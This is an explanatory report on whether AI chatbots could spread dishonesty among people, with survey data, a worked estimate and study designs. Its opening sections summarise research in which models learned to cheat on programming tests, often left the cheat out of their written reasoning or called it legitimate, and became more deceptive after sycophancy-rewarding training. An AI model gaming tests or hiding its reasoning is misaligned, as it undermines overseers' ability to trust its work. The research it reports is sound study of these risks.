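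To study how cheating spreads, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues first trained four small open models on documents containing facts about how the testing software worked. They then rewarded the models for solving programming problems whose tests were easy to get round. All four learned to cheat. Models given only one of these two kinds of training had almost no influence on other agents when they served as the source of examples.

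Nobody had to cheat to write the documents, so this isn't contagion in the strict sense. The models were then rewarded for using the technique. In another version, the researchers described the cheats in the models' instructions and sometimes prohibited them. Prohibition delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. Many models also left the cheat out of their written reasoning or described it as legitimate.

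Training on actual examples of cheating comes closer to contagion. Vaid cites several studies in which cheating learned on some tasks carried over to unrelated ones, including 2025 papers by MacDiarmid and co-authors and by Taylor and co-authors. In the Taylor study, learning to cheat on harmless tasks led to other kinds of bad behaviour. If developers train new models on the work of older agents, any cheating that was accepted in that work could do lasting damage. Vaid considers this an open question, and the experiments on teams don't answer it because the models in them never changed.

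Bad examples can make a model less honest even when they don't involve cheating. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on either sound or seriously mistaken medical advice, then tested it in unrelated situations that gave it an incentive to deceive. It deceived in 22% of cases after training on the sound advice and 34% after training on the mistaken advice.

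Small amounts of bad data affected some models and measures more than others. When mistaken medical advice made up 1% of otherwise ordinary training data, one measure of honesty fell by 25% in Qwen2.5 but by only 8% in Llama 3.1. On the deception test, Llama 3.1 showed no clear increase in deception until the share of mistaken advice reached 30%. At 5%, it deceived less often than after training on ordinary data alone, which suggests that some of these differences are noise.

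### Learning from users who want approval

Training a model on users' ratings could also make it less honest. Hu, Wang and colleagues simulated this with an AI therapist. Another language model played the users, some of whom wanted support for harmful plans. One had a history of alcoholism and a strong urge to start binge drinking again. The simulated users rated the therapist's replies, and the researchers trained the therapist on the highest-scoring conversations.

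The paper emphasises that 10% of such users were enough to make the model more deceptive. The deception rate was 30.5% with that share and 27.9% after the same training without such users. The published percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so the difference is only four or five answers. At 20%, the rate fell back to 28.8%. The test is too small for either result to show much about the effect of a minority of users.

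The pattern is more convincing when a larger share of users wanted approval for harmful plans. The rate rose to 33.5% when half of users did and to 36.5% when all of them did. A second training method, which also used the lowest-rated conversations as examples of what to avoid, produced a smaller rise, to 32.2%. On a separate test of whether the model stuck to facts under pressure, honesty scores fell from about 48 to 45 with the first method and to 41 with the second when only 5% of users wanted such approval. The effect is therefore plausible, but it is unclear how many such users it takes.

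These users rewarded replies that told them what they wanted to hear, and the model then became more deceptive in situations unrelated to therapy. The users had not lied to the model, so this may be a consequence of sycophancy rather than of copying dishonesty. Cheng and colleagues found that real users also rate flattering replies more highly, so the incentive exists outside the simulation. But the experiment used one small model and simulated users, and it trained the model directly on the conversations those users liked best. A developer that filters such conversations, or combines ratings with other training, might see a much smaller effect or none.

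## Could small effects add up across a whole population?

Small effects could add up, but nobody has measured some of the quantities needed to say by how much. For AI advice to make a population less honest, people have to ask about a tempting choice, some answers have to favour cheating, and some of those answers have to change what people do. The change may then last, and it may influence others. With rough numbers for each step, AI advice would add about 700 to 2,100 liars per million people who each face one temptation. In schools, where an effect might show up early, surveys have found little change in the total amount of cheating since chatbots arrived.

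### From question to conduct

Many people ask AI for personal advice. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults use chatbots and 10% use them for emotional support or advice. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* found that 18% of people in Britain have used AI for advice on personal problems. Some groups ask far more often. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that 45% of its 121 participants consulted a chatbot about personal decisions at least a few times a week. But 87% of those participants used chatbots at least a few times a week for some purpose, whereas about half of US adults don't use them at all.

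None of these surveys counted questions about whether to cheat. Of the chats in Anthropic's sample where people wanted guidance, 76% were about health, careers, relationships or money. Some of those may have involved a temptation to break a rule, but probably not many. The share of people who ask an AI about any particular temptation could be well below 10%.

There is also no figure for how often ordinary chatbots favour cheating when someone asks about it. The closest is Anthropic's figure of 9%, which covers sycophancy of any kind in chats where people seek guidance.

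In the die-roll experiment with GPT-J, advice to lie added about 14 full liars per 100 readers, with a plausible range of 4 to 24. This is the best estimate of how much such advice changes behaviour.

Outside the laboratory, people often say they follow an AI's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the control group. The control group's high rate suggests many people will report following almost any suggestion. People reported following high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. However, nobody checked what they had done, and following the advice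 rarely meant doing anything wrong.

Nobody has measured how long a push towards lying lasts, but there is some evidence on how long changes in moral judgments last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and was 6.81 two weeks later.

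Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out another explanation, that high ratings would have drifted back towards the middle anyway. Participants judged the same cases each time, as in the three-week study by Lyu and colleagues, so they may have remembered the arguments. The lenient chatbot had no clear effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer, so a more lenient opinion may have little effect on what people do.

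How long an AI answer's effect lasts matters because people are tempted to be dishonest more than once. An effect that disappears within an hour can influence one or two decisions, but one that lasts for months could influence dozens.

The last step is the influence of each new cheat on other people. The field studies estimated this multiplier at about 1.6 for financial advisers and about 3 for military cadets, though the true values could be close to 1.

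### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of people consult an AI about a temptation, that 5% of the answers favour cheating, and that such an answer raises lying by 14 percentage points. The direct effect on the whole population is

0.10 × 0.05 × 14 = 0.07 percentage points.

In a population of a million, 100,000 people ask, 5,000 get an answer that favours cheating, and 700 of those lie when they otherwise would not have. In the die-roll experiment, 4.8% of the people who read no advice were full liars, which would be 48,000 in a million. The AI would therefore increase the number of liars by about 1.5%.

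If those 700 people influence others, the total rises to 875 people (about 0.09 percentage points) with a multiplier of 1.25, or 2,100 (0.21 points) with a multiplier of 3. The table shows how the number of additional liars per million changes with the share of answers that favour cheating.

| Answers that favour cheating | No peer influence | Multiplier of 1.25 | Multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
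| 1% | 140 | 175 | 420 |
| 5% | 700 | 875 | 2,100 |
| 20% | 2,800 | 3,500 | 8,400 |
| 50% | 7,000 | 8,750 | 21,000 |

Using the higher multiplier instead of the lower one makes the result 2.4 times as large, while raising the share of answers from 1% to 50% makes it 50 times as large, and the 5% used here is a guess. The uncertainty about the 14 points also matters, since the range from 4 to 24 means the 700 could be anywhere from 200 to 1,200.

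The example also assumes that people would otherwise have received no advice. Some would have asked a friend, and if friends encourage cheating as often and as persuasively as the AI does, the AI causes no additional cheating. Anthropic found that 22% of people who wanted guidance mentioned having sought support elsewhere, but says it can't tell from its transcripts whom they would have asked instead of Claude. In the donation study by Maier and colleagues, the AI affirmed people's plans much more often than human advisers did. An AI might therefore be more permissive than a friend, although nobody in that study was planning to cheat.

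### Why the result is not a forecast

The 14 points and the multiplier of 3 come from very different situations. The die-roll participants hadn't asked for advice, risked nothing by lying and made one decision within minutes. People who ask a chatbot about cheating may be easier to persuade because they are already tempted, or harder to influence because they have already decided.

The cadets spent years together under an honour code and could see or hear about one another's cheating. A lie about a private die roll can't set an example unless others find out about it. Multiplying the 14 points by 3 therefore assumes that people learn about lies that the experiment was designed to hide. The multiplier also applies to the long run, but nobody has shown that the advice's effect lasts even a day.

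Multiplying averages can also give the wrong total, because the people who get the worst answers may be the easiest to sway. Suppose that half of the 100,000 people who ask are looking for an excuse. They press the chatbot until it favours cheating in 9% of cases, and such an answer raises their rate of lying by 24 percentage points. The other half get such an answer 1% of the time, and it raises their rate by 4 points. The averages are still 5% and 14 points, but the first half produces 1,080 additional liars and the second half 20, for a total of 1,100 instead of 700. If the people who press hardest had already decided to cheat, the total would be below 700.

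### One adviser for millions of people

Suppose a million people each ask a friend whether to pad an expense claim. Some friends are lax and others are strict, but these differences largely cancel out over a million conversations. If friends encourage cheating 5% of the time on average, they will encourage about 50,000 people to do it.

Now suppose that everyone asks the same AI model, and that its rate of encouragement is equally likely to be 0% or 10%. Either nobody hears encouragement or about 100,000 people do. The expected number is still 50,000, so a single adviser isn't worse on average. But any bias in the model affects the advice everyone gets, and it doesn't average out as more people ask.

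Errors in friends' advice cancel out only if the errors are independent. If most people think cheating an insurance company is harmless, asking many different friends won't remove that bias. Similarly, having several AI companies helps only if their models make different errors. In Pew's survey, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Copilot, so no single model advises everyone. But all eight models in the FIGS tests were sycophantic in at least a quarter of the scenarios, so different companies' models share some of the bias.

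It is also easier to correct one model than to correct the advice of a million friends. When Anthropic roughly halved sycophancy about relationships in a new version of Claude, everyone who used that version got the improvement. Some corrections may be simple. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's team made a model more critical by telling it to begin its answer with "wait a minute". But a bad update can spread just as quickly, and a correction doesn't undo what people have already done on a model's advice.

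### Words that spread from chatbots to speech

Chatbots seem to have changed people's choice of words on a large scale. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase" unusually often, and these words soon became more common in writing. That is weak evidence that people's own habits changed, because writers can paste in a chatbot's text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that at least 13.5% of the abstracts added to PubMed, a database of medical research, in 2024 had been processed by a language model.

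Unscripted speech is a better test. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 episodes of conversational podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, which they have since extended with data up to April 2026. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out, they combined other words, which ChatGPT does not favour, into a mix whose use had closely tracked that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This method is called a synthetic control.

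Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than the mix predicted (uncertainty range 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though only 13 of these increases were clear. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the test using earlier dates as the release date. The rise in "delve" was smaller outside science, education and business. It was about 9% in a general sample of podcasts, and in sports podcasts the word became slightly less common. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also reports a moderate rise in AI-favoured words in unscripted speech, but it does not estimate what would have happened without AI.

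Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

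The rise in the use of "delve" didn't last. In the final six months of the podcast data, the word was 15% less common than predicted in science and technology and 35% less common in the general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid it once it became known as a sign of AI. OpenAI's newer models also use it less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", have stayed more common.

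A chatbot may influence people who never use it. In a computer simulation by the same researchers, simulated people in a network picked up words from those they were connected to, while one speaker always used the same word. That speaker changed the population's vocabulary much more when connected to many people than when placed at random, and the word reached people with no direct contact with the speaker. The simulation shows how this could happen but does not measure how often it does.

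Dishonesty may not spread the way words do. People usually pick up a word without noticing, and they neither gain anything nor break a rule by using it, whereas people who pad an expense claim generally know what they are doing. The money might make them easier to influence than the podcast speakers, but the risk of punishment or shame might make them harder. Everyone in a conversation can also hear the words used, while people who cheat try to hide it. The podcasts show that people can pick up a chatbot's habits within 18 months, but they don't show that people can pick up its moral views.

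### Cheating at school since chatbots

Surveys suggest that the way pupils cheat has changed more than how much they cheat. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024) compares anonymous answers from three high schools before and after ChatGPT's release and reports that cheating stayed relatively stable. That comparison was early, though, and in autumn 2023 nearly a third of US teenagers had never heard of ChatGPT, according to Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024).

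Later surveys have found much the same. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) covers 4,354 students at six US schools a year and a half after the release, and concludes that AI had not changed patterns of academic integrity. Challenge Success' *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026) covers the period up to autumn 2025, with between 6,499 and 22,460 students in each period surveyed. Most kinds of cheating remained stable. Unauthorised use of AI rose slightly, while students worked together less often on tasks they were supposed to do alone. Copying homework also fell, but by less.

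These surveys are evidence against a large rise in cheating, but they all rely on students' own admissions and are too small to detect an effect like the one in the worked example. Even if the 4,354 students had been a random sample, the margin of error on a percentage could be as large as 1.5 points, about seven times the 0.21 points in the example with a multiplier of 3.

Surveys may also miss cheating that students don't admit to. The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* describes a class at Brown University where half of the students' apparent knowledge disappeared once they could no longer use AI. But this was one class in one term, and a fall in marks can't show how many students cheated, since an exam without AI may also be an exam without notes or help from friends. The fall also can't show how many of the same students would have cheated in some other way before chatbots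 existed. Sarat (2026), in *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating*, argues that the problem existed long before ChatGPT.

Many teenagers believe that cheating with AI is common. *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,458 teenagers, nearly 60% of whom said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat very or somewhat often. Such a belief, called a descriptive norm, could encourage more students to cheat. The survey doesn't show that 60% of students cheat, since a few well-known cases could convince a whole school that cheating is common.

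There is little evidence on whether students influence one another's use of AI. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that 474 students at a liberal arts college thought, on average, that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. Groups of students who used AI more also gave higher estimates. They may have used it because they thought others did, or they may have based their estimates on themselves and their friends. Much of this use was presumably allowed. No study seems to have isolated the effect of peers on AI-assisted cheating.

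AI might even weaken the influence of classmates. Students in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) described turning to AI for help instead of to each other, and feeling ashamed of using it in front of their peers. Unlike copying a classmate's homework, cheating with a chatbot doesn't require another student to know about it. If fewer people see each act of cheating, each act should influence fewer people, and the multiplier from the military academies would be too high. But students can still come to believe that everyone cheats with AI without seeing anyone do it.

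### Honest advice, punishment and disapproval

Chatbots can also discourage cheating, and a very small effect would be enough to offset the harm in the worked example, where 5,000 people got an answer that favoured cheating. Suppose the other 95,000 people who asked were all advised to be honest, and this reduced the share of full liars among them by 0.74 percentage points, from 4.8% to about 4.1%. That would prevent about 700 lies and cancel out the whole direct effect. The die-roll experiment found no sign that advice to be honest reduces lying, but it was far too small to detect an effect of this size.

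AI can at least make people's moral judgments stricter. When the chatbot in the experiment by Teng and colleagues argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and it was 4.67 two weeks later. Only 26 participants had given a rating low enough to get this argument. They were also judging an imaginary manager, so being stricter didn't lose them money the way reporting a die roll honestly does.

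Punishment can limit the spread of cheating if people get caught. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, bad advice led to milder punishment for selfish choices. If the same is true of cheating, such advice could both encourage cheating and reduce the penalty for it.

Social disapproval of AI use may also hold people back. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether people would pay to punish others for using a language model. Workers first counted emojis in five pictures and earned a bonus of 20p for each correct answer. Some could click a button to see a language model's answer, which was always right. Then 491 people, representative of the UK population, each received 40p and could spend some of it to destroy the bonuses of workers who had got everything right. They gained nothing by doing so, and each penny they spent destroyed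 5p.

On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had used the model for all five pictures, compared with about 10% for workers who had no access to it. The more often a worker had used the model, the more participants destroyed. Each participant made 13 such decisions about different workers, which may have drawn attention to how much each worker had used AI, but the results were similar when the researchers looked only at the first set of decisions.

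The workers had permission to use the model, so they weren't cheating. The experiment therefore shows that people disapprove of unearned rewards, or of AI users, rather than of dishonesty. People could well disapprove more strongly of AI-assisted cheating, but the researchers did not test this.

Disapproval can also give people a reason to lie. Some workers reported their own use of the model, and participants saw only what they reported. Participants destroyed 32% of the bonus for workers who admitted using it every time, but 11.5% for those who said they had never used it. A worker who had used it throughout could save about 21p of a £1 bonus by denying it. Participants seem to have suspected that some workers were lying, because they punished workers who said they had not used the model slightly more than workers who they knew had not used it.

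This disapproval may weaken as AI becomes more common. Participants who regularly used language models increased their punishment less as a worker's use rose. Using AI may have made them more tolerant, or they may have started using it because they already saw nothing wrong with it. We would expect disapproval to fade as more people take up AI only if using it makes people more tolerant.

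## How could the spread of dishonesty from AI be measured?

The most reliable way is to randomly choose who gets a particular AI assistant, giving it to more people in some groups than in others, and then compare how honest the people without it are across the groups. Nobody appears to have done this for dishonesty, although researchers have run a similar experiment with patients and doctors in a Chinese hospital. Other designs are cheaper or closer to everyday life, but they depend on assumptions that are harder to defend.

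### Friends who share a chatbot

If two friends start padding their expense claims in the same month, one may have copied the other. But if both use the same chatbot, and an update has made it more likely to excuse padding, each may have changed independently of the other. An update to a widely used model is a common shock, like the collapsing bridge in Shalizi and Thomas's example, and can affect millions of people on the same day.

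Small investors may already be trading alike without seeing one another's trades, because ChatGPT gives them similar answers. Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) compared US share trading during 21 ChatGPT outages with trading at the same times of day in the week before each one. Within an industry, the strongest common pattern in share prices normally accounted for 20.8% of their five-minute movements, but only 14.1% during outages. Small investors also traded about 6% less during outages. The data don't show which investors used ChatGPT, but if it was giving many of them similar answers, anyone who looked only at their trades could have mistaken the similarity for imitation.

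Similarity between friends causes a further problem that a bigger survey can't solve. Shalizi and Thomas proved that data on who is friends with whom and how each person behaves are not enough alone to separate influence from similarity. Suppose Ann and Ben became friends because both like taking risks, which no survey has recorded. Ann's cheating last term suggests that she likes risk and, because friends tend to be alike, that Ben does too. It therefore helps predict whether Ben will cheat this term, even if he never hears what Ann did.

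Taking Ben's past cheating into account doesn't remove the problem, because one term's conduct reveals only part of his taste for risk. Adding a third friend to the data or assuming that every effect is linear doesn't remove it either. Shalizi and Thomas found that one-sided friendships, which some researchers had hoped to use, can also mislead. If Ben names Ann as a friend but she doesn't name him, her behaviour should influence his more than his influences hers. Yet when they simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, one-sided friendships could still produce the expected imbalance.

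Researchers can distinguish cheating that spreads between friends from similar people becoming friends if they measure every trait that leads people both to cheat and to become friends, which is difficult. One careful study that Shalizi and Thomas discuss used 46 characteristics of each person and could still have missed one that mattered. Studies of chatbots could also miss which chatbot each person uses, since friends may recommend the same one to each other. Choosing who gets the AI by lottery avoids these problems because the choice doesn't depend on anyone's taste for risk or choice of friends.

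### Three effects to estimate

Let Y(r, s) be the share of people who cheat when a share s of their group uses the AI. The r is 1 for people who use it themselves and 0 for people who don't. The effect of the AI on its users is then

Y(1, s) − Y(0, s).

The spillover to people who never see its output is

Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0),

which compares non-users in a group where some people use the AI with people in a group where nobody does. The total effect is the change in cheating across the whole group, and a little algebra shows that it equals

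s × (effect on users) + spillover.

Suppose 20% of a school's pupils cheat when nobody has a permissive chatbot, and once half of them have it, 32% of users and 22% of non-users cheat. The effect on users is the 10-percentage-point gap between them and non-users, and the spillover is the 2-point rise among non-users. Cheating across the school rises by 7 points, which is half of the 10-point effect, because half the pupils use the chatbot, plus the 2-point spillover. A company that only compared users with non-users would miss the spillover and estimate an overall rise of 5 points.

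A spillover from chatbot users to non-users can have several causes. Non-users might cheat more because they see users cheat (contagion), because users repeat the chatbot's excuses to them, or because teachers give up enforcing the rules. Researchers who find a spillover in an experiment still have to work out which of these caused it.

### Varying how many people have the AI

Two-stage randomisation, described by Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026) in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, can estimate all three effects. Researchers first randomly choose what share of each group will get the treatment, such as none, a quarter or half, and then randomly choose who in each group gets it. Comparing treated and untreated people in the same group gives the effect on users, and comparing untreated people between groups gives the spillover. An update to a chatbot that everyone already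 uses reaches every group alike, so it can't by itself create a difference between them.

The method is well established outside AI research. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) lists studies that have used it to evaluate cash transfers, school vouchers, job-search help and loans. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) reports convincing evidence that a programme to improve school attendance also affected pupils it did not target.

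The first stage isn't strictly necessary. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that a single lottery can be enough if every possible assignment has some chance of occurring. If a researcher flips a coin for each pupil, some classes will end up with more AI users than others. But in classes of 20, only about one class in 24 would have five or fewer users, or 15 or more, so the researcher would learn little about what happens when very few or nearly all pupils use an AI.

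The design assumes that groups don't influence one another. If pupils in a class without the AI have friends in a class with it, cheating may change in both, and the spillover will look too small. Using whole schools instead of classes reduces this problem but leaves fewer groups to compare. In simulations based on a cash-transfer experiment in Malawi that had few areas at each level of treatment, Liu and colleagues found that conventional methods could falsely indicate large spillovers. The design also assumes that only the number of users in a group matters, which would be wrong if one popular pupil influences a class more than five quiet ones.

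The hospital experiment shows that the method is promising but can easily miss a spillover. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly chose 117 of 179 doctors at a public hospital in Sichuan. A random half of those doctors' patients who booked online received a link to a medical chatbot before their visit. None of the other 62 doctors' patients received the link. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it discussed medicines but recommended diagnostic tests freely. Among the chosen doctors' patients, those with the link were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test.

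Patients without the link got much the same treatment whether or not their doctor was also seeing patients who had it. So the chatbot's advice doesn't seem to have spread to them through the doctors. But patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had a link. Those visits made up about one in twelve of the chosen doctors' online appointments, which may have been too few to change a doctor's habits. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to this level of use.

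### Offering the AI instead of assigning it

Researchers can rarely make people use a chatbot, but they can choose at random whom to offer it to. In this encouragement design, the offer is an instrumental variable, which means that it changes whether people use the AI and doesn't affect their behaviour in any other way. Researchers divide the effect of the offer by the share of people who took it up to get the effect of using the AI. In the hospital, the offer had an effect of 4.6 points and 17.1% of people took it up, so the effect of using the AI was about 27 points.

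This estimate would be too high if the offer itself affected people's behavior. The hospital sent a separate message encouraging patients to use the chatbot, and that alone could have led some of them to question their doctors more. Likewise, offering pupils an assistant that discourages cheating could remind them of the rules even if they never open it. The result also applies only to people who accept the offer. Chen and colleagues found that younger and employed patients were more likely to use the chatbot. Pupils who choose to use an honesty assistant may need it less than those who don't.

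Low take-up also means the experiment needs more participants. When only 17% of people accept, the difference between the groups is 17% of what it would be if everyone did, so detecting it takes about 34 times as many participants.

The simple version also fails when people influence one another, because an offer to Ann might change what Ben does. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (2016) describes a version that allows for this. To find out how Ann's use of an AI affects Ben, researchers could randomly decide whether to encourage Ann to use it, then measure what Ben does. *Estimating Network Effects Using Naturally Occurring Peer Notification Queue Counterfactuals* (2019) recommends phone and email notifications as the encouragement, since they are already widely used and only the recipient sees them. Ann's notification must affect Ben only through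 her use of the AI, so the design fails if she tells him about the message.

### Passing behaviour down a chain

In a transmission chain, each participant sees what the previous one did and then acts. Researchers can now mix people and AI in such chains. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes chains that planned, wrote, reviewed and revised a story, in which a person did one of these jobs and AI agents did the rest. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), each AI agent received only the previous agent's text, and people read and judged the final text.

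A chain experiment on honesty could start with a die-roll report from either a person or an AI agent, chosen at random to be true or false. The first participant would see both the roll and the report, then roll and report with only the next participant watching, and so on. This would measure how far the first lie's influence travels. If seeing a lie instead of an honest report raises a person's chance of lying by d, the first lie raises the nth participant's chance by dⁿ. In the first Berlin experiment by Goerg and colleagues, d was 0.20. At that rate, the effect would be 20 percentage points on the first participant, 4 on the second and 0.8 on the third.

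A single chain therefore makes dishonesty seem to die out quickly, but outside the laboratory several people may see the same lie. If six people saw each lie, and nobody saw more than one report, each lie would lead to 6 × 0.20, or 1.2, further lies, and lying would spread. The main weakness of the design is that it measures only how strongly one person influences the next. The spread of dishonesty also depends on how many people see each lie, which the researchers set in advance. Participants may also lie less because they know that someone will see their roll.

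### Mapping who can influence whom

When researchers know which pupils are friends, they don't have to treat a whole class as one group. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, use an "exposure mapping", a rule that turns the full list of who got the treatment into a description of what each person experienced. A simple rule would sort pupils into four types by whether they have the AI and whether at least one friend does.

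If a lottery decides which pupils get the AI, pupils with more friends are more likely to have a friend who gets it. If each pupil has a 50% chance of getting the AI, a pupil with one friend has a 50% chance of having a friend with it, and a pupil with ten friends has a 99.9% chance. Simply comparing pupils whose friends have the AI with pupils whose friends don't would therefore mostly compare popular pupils with unpopular ones.

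Aronow and Samii correct for this by weighting each pupil by one divided by the chance of the exposure that pupil ended up with. A pupil with two friends has a 75% chance that at least one of them has the AI and a 25% chance that neither does. That pupil counts 1.33 times if at least one friend has the AI and 4 times if neither does. The analysis has to leave out pupils without friends, because they could never have had a friend with the AI.

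The method works only if the mapping includes all the ways pupils learn about cheating from each other. If it counts only close friends but pupils learn about cheating in a group chat for their whole year group, many pupils classed as unexposed will have seen the same things as the exposed pupils, and the study will underestimate the spillover. Researchers should also record friendships before giving pupils the AI, since it could change who spends time with whom.

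Aronow and Samii applied their method to a programme against conflict among American middle-school pupils, in which schools and then pupils within them were chosen at random. They point out that an exposure mapping doesn't show how an effect spreads. If pupils behave better when a friend has joined the programme, they may be copying the friend or may have heard about the programme. The method would have the same limit if it were applied to an AI that discourages cheating.

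### Updates, outages and bans

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using changes in a platform's safety filters or in the law as natural experiments, in which people's access to AI changes without a researcher arranging it. They also warn that people who don't use AI may still be exposed to it through their social networks and the institutions they deal with. This exposure may change their behaviour too, so non-users are an imperfect comparison group.

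Model updates look promising for measuring the spread of dishonesty because they change the advice itself. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and pushed back more. If sycophancy encourages cheating, cheating should have fallen more among heavy users than among light ones after the switch. But the switch came just before a new school year, when pupils' habits change anyway. It was also incomplete. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily made GPT-4o the default for paying customers again after users protested.

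Researchers may not know when a model has changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared tests of ChatGPT-5 run through the developer interface in August and October 2025 and found that the model's behaviour had reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes running an identical test on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. A large effect in May had vanished by June, which the paper attributes to an unannounced update.

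A gradual rollout makes a better natural experiment than a sudden update because it leaves some people to compare with. The petition website Change.org introduced an AI writing tool region by region. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares petitions from the United States, Britain and Canada with those from Australia, before and after the tool arrived. This method, called difference-in-differences, calculates

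(after − before, where people got the AI) − (after − before, where they did not).

Comparing changes in dishonesty between a region that adopts an AI and one that doesn't assumes that both regions would have changed by the same amount without the AI. It also assumes that the AI doesn't affect the comparison region, which a study of spillovers can't assume. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) offers a way to separate the effect of a region's own adoption from the effect of adoption elsewhere, but researchers need to know which regions are connected.

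Researchers could compare unsupervised online exams taken during a chatbot outage with exams taken at the same hour on other days. Outages are useful for this because they start and end at known times and are usually unrelated to how honest people are. For example, OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) traces a 91-minute disruption to a faulty internal experiment. Researchers would need to account for who lost access, since OpenAI cut off free users first to restore the service, and for people who switched to another chatbot.

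A more basic limit is that people can't use AI to cheat during an outage, but they keep any excuses and beliefs they have already picked up from AI. Studying outages could therefore reveal a good deal about how people delegate cheating to AI, but very little about how dishonesty spreads from it.

Bans last longer than that, and Italy blocked ChatGPT from the start of April 2023 until the end of the month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Because of Easter, they had only four normal working days to study after the ban began. People in Italy could still use rival chatbots, and they appear to have quickly turned to tools to bypass the block.

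The results also depended heavily on the method of analysis. An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered about 8,000 professionals and reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% for two days. The later version found no systematic change in the overall output of experienced programmers and a rise in the output of less experienced ones. Cheating is harder to count than code, so a study of cheating during a ban would probably be even less reliable.

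### A study of school classes

Two-stage randomisation is the best of these designs for measuring spillovers, and schools suit it because pupils are already grouped into classes. Suppose every pupil in a school system uses the same AI assistant for homework. Researchers create a second version that argues against cheating whenever a pupil asks for help cheating. They randomly choose which classes of 20 will keep the ordinary version and which will be mixed. In each mixed class, ten randomly chosen pupils get the new version.

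After a term, the pupils who still have the ordinary version each roll a die in private and report the number for money. They have never used the new version, so if those in mixed classes report fewer sixes, the cause must be something that reached them from the rest of the class. The equation is

y = a + gS + u + e.

Here y is 1 if a pupil reports a six and 0 otherwise, and S is the share of the class with the new version, either 0 or 0.5. As in the linear-in-means model, u covers everything else the class shares and e covers what is specific to the pupil. The lottery makes u unrelated to S, so a simple comparison of classes gives an unbiased estimate of g. If pupils report sixes 22% of the time in ordinary classes and 20% in mixed ones, the spillover is −2 percentage points and g is −0.02/0.5, or −0.04.

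If the pupils with the new version roll too, a longer equation gives all three effects:

y = a + tD + gS + hDS + u + e.

D is 1 for pupils with the new version and 0 for the rest. The effect on users is t + hS, the spillover is gS, and the total effect is S(t + hS) + gS. With only two kinds of class, researchers have to assume that the spillover grows in proportion to S. Adding classes in which a quarter or three quarters of pupils have the new version would test this assumption, which would fail if pupils did not respond until most of their classmates had changed.

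Pupils could show one another the new assistant's replies, so the researchers should ask about this at the end of the term. Teachers who notice more honest work in mixed classes might also supervise everyone differently. Both effects would be spillovers but not contagion.

### How many pupils would it take?

Die rolls are so noisy that the study would have to be very large. The usual aim is 80% power, which means that the study would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of pupils needed in each arm is

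(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

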